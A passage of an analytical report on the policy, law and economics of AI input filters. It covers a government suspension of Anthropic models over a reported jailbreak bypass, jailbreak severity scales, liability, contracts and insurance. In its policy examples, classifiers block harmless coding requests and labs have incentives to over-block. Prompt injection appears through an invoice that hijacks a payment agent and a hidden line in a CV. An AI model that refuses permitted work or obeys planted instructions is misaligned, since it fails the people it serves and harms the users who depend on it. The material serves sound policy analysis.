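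Anthropic objected that attackers gained nothing new from this. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that no lab can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

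The government didn't publish the order or its reasons at the time. HEAL Security reported that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited a power to control emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military or intelligence services would use the models. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

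Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details beyond a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

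The public evidence about the bypass favors Anthropic, which named weaker models that could do the same work. A cybersecurity chief executive who saw the findings told Fortune (2026) that the research wasn't geared toward offensive purposes. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share. Both sides of the dispute over Anthropic's behavior rely on anonymous sources.

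The legal approach was also new, so no lab could have looked up beforehand how strong its filter had to be. The Commerce Department often sends private letters that restrict chip exports to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

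The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards too, it is less clear why the model had to go offline.

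### Who paid for the suspension and the fix

Fable's users lost the model for 18 full days. Most could use Opus 4.8 instead, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Mythos users had no equally good substitute for finding flaws in their own software. The government let some US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure return to Mythos on June 26, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Foreign partners had to wait longer.

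Anthropic lost sales and had to assign staff to the problem. The dispute also created work for companies that had no part in it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

Programmers probably bore the most lasting burden, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If programmers sent 20 million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 2,000, it would block 10,000 extra requests. At three minutes wasted per block, programmers would lose 500 hours a day.

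If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, outside parties gained almost nothing from those 500 hours, because an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. Anthropic still got its product back on the market. If the officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the hours may have been well worth spending.

Orders like this one can also push a lab to block too much. Suppose a model brings in $10 million a day, so an 18-day suspension costs $180 million in sales. Removing a 5% chance of another suspension is then worth $9 million to the lab. The lab would install a classifier that removed this risk and cost it $2 million in lost business, even if the classifier wasted $20 million of users' time and prevented no attacks. In the earlier threshold formula, the order makes the lab bear a large penalty for a missed jailbreak, however little harm the jailbreak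 does.

The suspension also gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled jailbreak reports well, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The company opened a reporting program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Outside researchers do this work unpaid, whereas Anthropic's earlier bounties offered up to $35,000 for one report. AI Frontiers found that most labs exclude jailbreaks from such programs.

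The new classifier is the clearest documented effect of the order on an input defense. The order doesn't explain why Fable already had strong safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about how serious the Amazon finding was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks.

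A reviewer scores the jailbreak on the four criteria described earlier: how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. It gets the top score on the first if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. On the last, a technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that took months of specialist work and stays confidential gets zero.

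The scores add up to a provisional level, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine it with another open weakness.

The Amazon finding would score CJS-0 if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same. If the account in Fox Business is right, it would score high for what it adds to attackers' tools and probably for how widely it works. A shared scale would have made it clear that the two sides disagreed about a testable fact, but someone trusted would still have had to run the test, because a lab has a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own models.

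One lab's weak safeguards can also lower the rating that the scale gives to jailbreaks of another lab's model. If a rival's model will already write an exploit for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets Fable to write it adds nothing to what attackers can do. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, and it spares honest users a pointless filter. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful lab can set the standard for all of them.

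The draft scale also doesn't account for how much a fix would disrupt honest users. A lab could reasonably take a month to fix a low-rated jailbreak if an immediate fix would block thousands of programmers. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

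The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, the score security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. If governments adopt such a system, a lab could at least tell which findings might get its model suspended.

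### European law

Two EU laws are relevant to input defenses. The AI Act requires companies to take precautions and sets fines for those that don't, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation.

The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have. These labs must test their models against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, but labs have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. Since August 2026, the European Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

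Businesses further down the supply chain also have duties when they use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. In the opening example, the maker of the recruiter's CV tool would have to protect it against inputs designed to make the model go wrong, which plausibly include a hidden line in a CV. The recruiter, as the "deployer", would have to follow the maker's instructions, have a person oversee the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for such uses to as late as December 2027.

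So far, these laws have most clearly affected the documents that labs publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework based mainly on the EU's code of practice for model providers, but warns that the template doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels. A lab can improve its framework without changing its filter, though a published promise is easier to enforce.

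The Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and, in technically difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link.

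A lab may be liable along with the app maker if its model is a defective component of the app. A criminal's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce their liability to the victim. But it isn't clear when a court would call a model defective because somebody jailbroke it. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no lab's model resists every jailbreak. A model that someone with no expertise could jailbreak using a trick published months earlier would be easier to call defective than one that took experts 1,700 hours to break.

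The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam would have to rely on another law. A broader proposal on AI liability might have made some claims for such losses easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The directive also excludes free open-source software that its developer supplies outside a business, so developers of the systems with the weakest safeguards may face no liability.

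### US state laws and court cases

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. It sets no standard for how well a filter must work. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of one day's sales for the lab in the suspension example. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws could face lawsuits, because a federal executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

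Another California law, AB 316, affects claims for compensation more directly. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

In most states, a victim has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a teenage user, and the parties later agreed to settle. Someone injured by an attacker who had a model's help would have a harder case, because she never used the product and the lab would argue that the attacker's crime caused her injury. She would have to persuade a court that the crime was foreseeable and that a reasonable filter would have stopped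 it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it sent both companies civil subpoenas, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

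On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received demands too. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These events don't show that Anthropic did anything wrong or changed its filters.

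The FTC requested marketing materials in its inquiry, and it could call a lab's advertising deceptive if the lab doesn't maintain the safeguards it advertises. The lab could respond by improving the safeguards or, more cheaply, by promising less. The agency can also examine how companies charge for services, which could in principle include charges for blocked requests.

Investors may become another source of pressure. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. US securities law lets investors sue over misleading filings, so a company that sells shares has good reason to disclose its risks fully. This disclosure protects the company from shareholder lawsuits but does little for anyone harmed by the model.

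### What API contracts say

The lab and the API customer divide losses between themselves by contract. In 2025, the standard commercial terms of Anthropic and OpenAI limited the lab's liability in most cases to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses, such as lost profits.

Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for a model and builds an accounting agent with it. An instruction planted in an invoice makes the agent send $2 million to a thief. Even if a court blames the model, the company can recover at most $120,000, or 6% of its loss. The lab therefore has little contractual reason to train the model against such attacks, although it may do so to keep customers.

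Both labs also promise to indemnify customers, which means covering certain claims that others bring against them. These are mainly intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model's answer infringes a copyright. But if someone sues the lab because a customer broke its usage policy, the customer has to cover the lab's costs. This gives an app maker a reason to police its users, but only up to what it can pay, and a startup with $50,000 in the bank can't cover a $5 million claim.

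Contracts can also call for a particular input defense. Microsoft has offered customers of its OpenAI service copyright indemnity on the condition that they take precautions, including jailbreak detection. A customer who turns off the jailbreak filter to reduce false positives could lose the indemnity. The filter mainly protects against copyright claims here, but it can also block other misuse.

A contract doesn't bind people who aren't party to it, and the new EU directive forbids companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. The table shows what different people could claim from the lab under the directive and under a typical contract.

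| Who suffers the loss | EU Product Liability Directive | Contract with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisoned by a user who jailbroke a model | Possible claim, if a court finds the product defective | No contract |
| Pensioner who loses savings to an AI-written scam | No claim for a purely financial loss | No contract |
| Company whose hijacked agent pays a thief | No claim, because the directive covers only individuals | Up to a year's fees at most |
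| Biologist whose harmless question a filter blocks | No claim for lost time | Usually nothing |

Stricter liability for injuries would make missed attacks more expensive for a lab but leave wrongful blocks almost free. This would help where labs block too little, but it would make things worse for honest users where labs already block too much, unless customers leave or the lab pays for a more accurate classifier.

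### What insurers cover

Insurance could in principle reward good defenses, as some home insurers charge less for a house with an alarm. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million through a hijacked agent. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $150,000 to cover it. If a filter halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium, the company saves $75,000 a year and has a financial reason to pay $40,000 for the filter.

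For this to work, insurers have to offer the cover and be able to assess the filter. Many are uneasy about offering it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to almost any claim involving the use of AI. A company that knows its policy has such an exclusion has more reason to prevent losses, because it would bear them itself.

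Cyber insurance may still pay when a criminal hijacks a company's AI agent, depending on how the policy defines a security failure or a fraudulent payment. Armilla sells specialist policies, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has AI agents tested against its own safety standard and links the results to insurance.

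These specialist insurers could give vendors a direct financial reason to resist prompt injection. It is uncertain whether they have changed many products yet, because insurers need years of claims to price a risk well and the attacks keep changing. Insurance is also poorly suited to the worst misuse, since a policy might cover $50 million of damage while a successful biological attack could cost thousands of times more. Liability policies don't pay for the hours users lose to false positives, so insurers have no reason to discourage a filter that blocks too much.

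### Do customers leave strict models?

The evidence that customers leave models that refuse too much is thin. The earlier examples of Loukides and the routing company's users show that skilled users can switch easily, but they don't show how many people do.

Anthropic's sales are another piece of weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter began with Fable's return and its new coding filter, and the broad biology classifier stayed in place until August. But rivals also released new models that year, and such fast growth would probably have slowed at some point anyway. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

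The labs' behavior is better evidence that they fear losing customers. Anthropic loosened its filters in August and September, and both it and OpenAI publicized their lower refusal rates. They wouldn't have done so if they thought buyers were indifferent. The loosening is also a documented change to deployed filters, but competition is only one likely reason for it, along with better classifiers and complaints from scientists.

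Customers see fewer refusals whether a lab builds a more accurate classifier or lets more suspicious requests through. Independent tests could help them tell the difference. Artificial Analysis introduced an index on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with its own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak methods. The index is too new to have changed what people buy.

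Anyone who combines the two kinds of error into one score has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose model A misses 1% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while model B misses 10% and refuses 1%. If both errors count equally, A gets 21 penalty points and B gets 11, so B looks better. If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, A gets 30 points and B gets 101, so A looks better. A lawyer choosing a writing assistant might prefer B, while people who could be harmed by its misuse would prefer A.

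### Buyers who ask for protection

Some customers pay for defenses. Amazon charges for its filters, and the London startup in Constantin's article sells banks a layer of checks for their agents. Regulated firms also influenced how Anthropic monitors for misuse, since it designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers.

Most of these buyers want to protect themselves, not outsiders. High prices don't show that buyers value protecting outsiders, because it would be hard to separate what customers pay for a model's safeguards from what they pay for its abilities.

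FAR.AI's July 2026 tests found a wide gap between labs, which suggests that buyers don't strongly prefer models that resist misuse. If they did, the weaker labs would have had to catch up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reported the results, also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that other developers already run in their products, so the weaker labs don't need a scientific breakthrough to improve. They may lack the staff, or they may expect to gain too little from the work.

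A large gap also suggests that competition hasn't forced the careful labs to drop their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs while rivals sold models with weaker ones, perhaps because customers had few equally good alternatives. That could change if a model with weak safeguards became the best available.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's safety framework has a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) criticizes this clause. Under the conditions OpenAI attached when it introduced the clause in 2025, it has to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor.

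The clause is reasonable to the extent that a strict filter mostly burdens honest users once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But two labs with similar clauses could take turns loosening their safeguards, each citing the other's changes as the reason. The condition about staying more protective limits this only if someone can measure whose safeguards are stronger, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

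A rule that binds every lab would remove much of the temptation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for wider identity checks on customers. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-sale filing, Anthropic will not slow AI development on its own because it thinks this would work only if the whole industry did it.

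These companies would gain commercially from such rules. A lab that already runs expensive safeguards would recover more of their cost if its rivals had to run them too, as in the earlier example with four equal firms. Small developers would have more trouble covering the fixed costs of testing and identity checks, and their customers could have fewer models to choose from.
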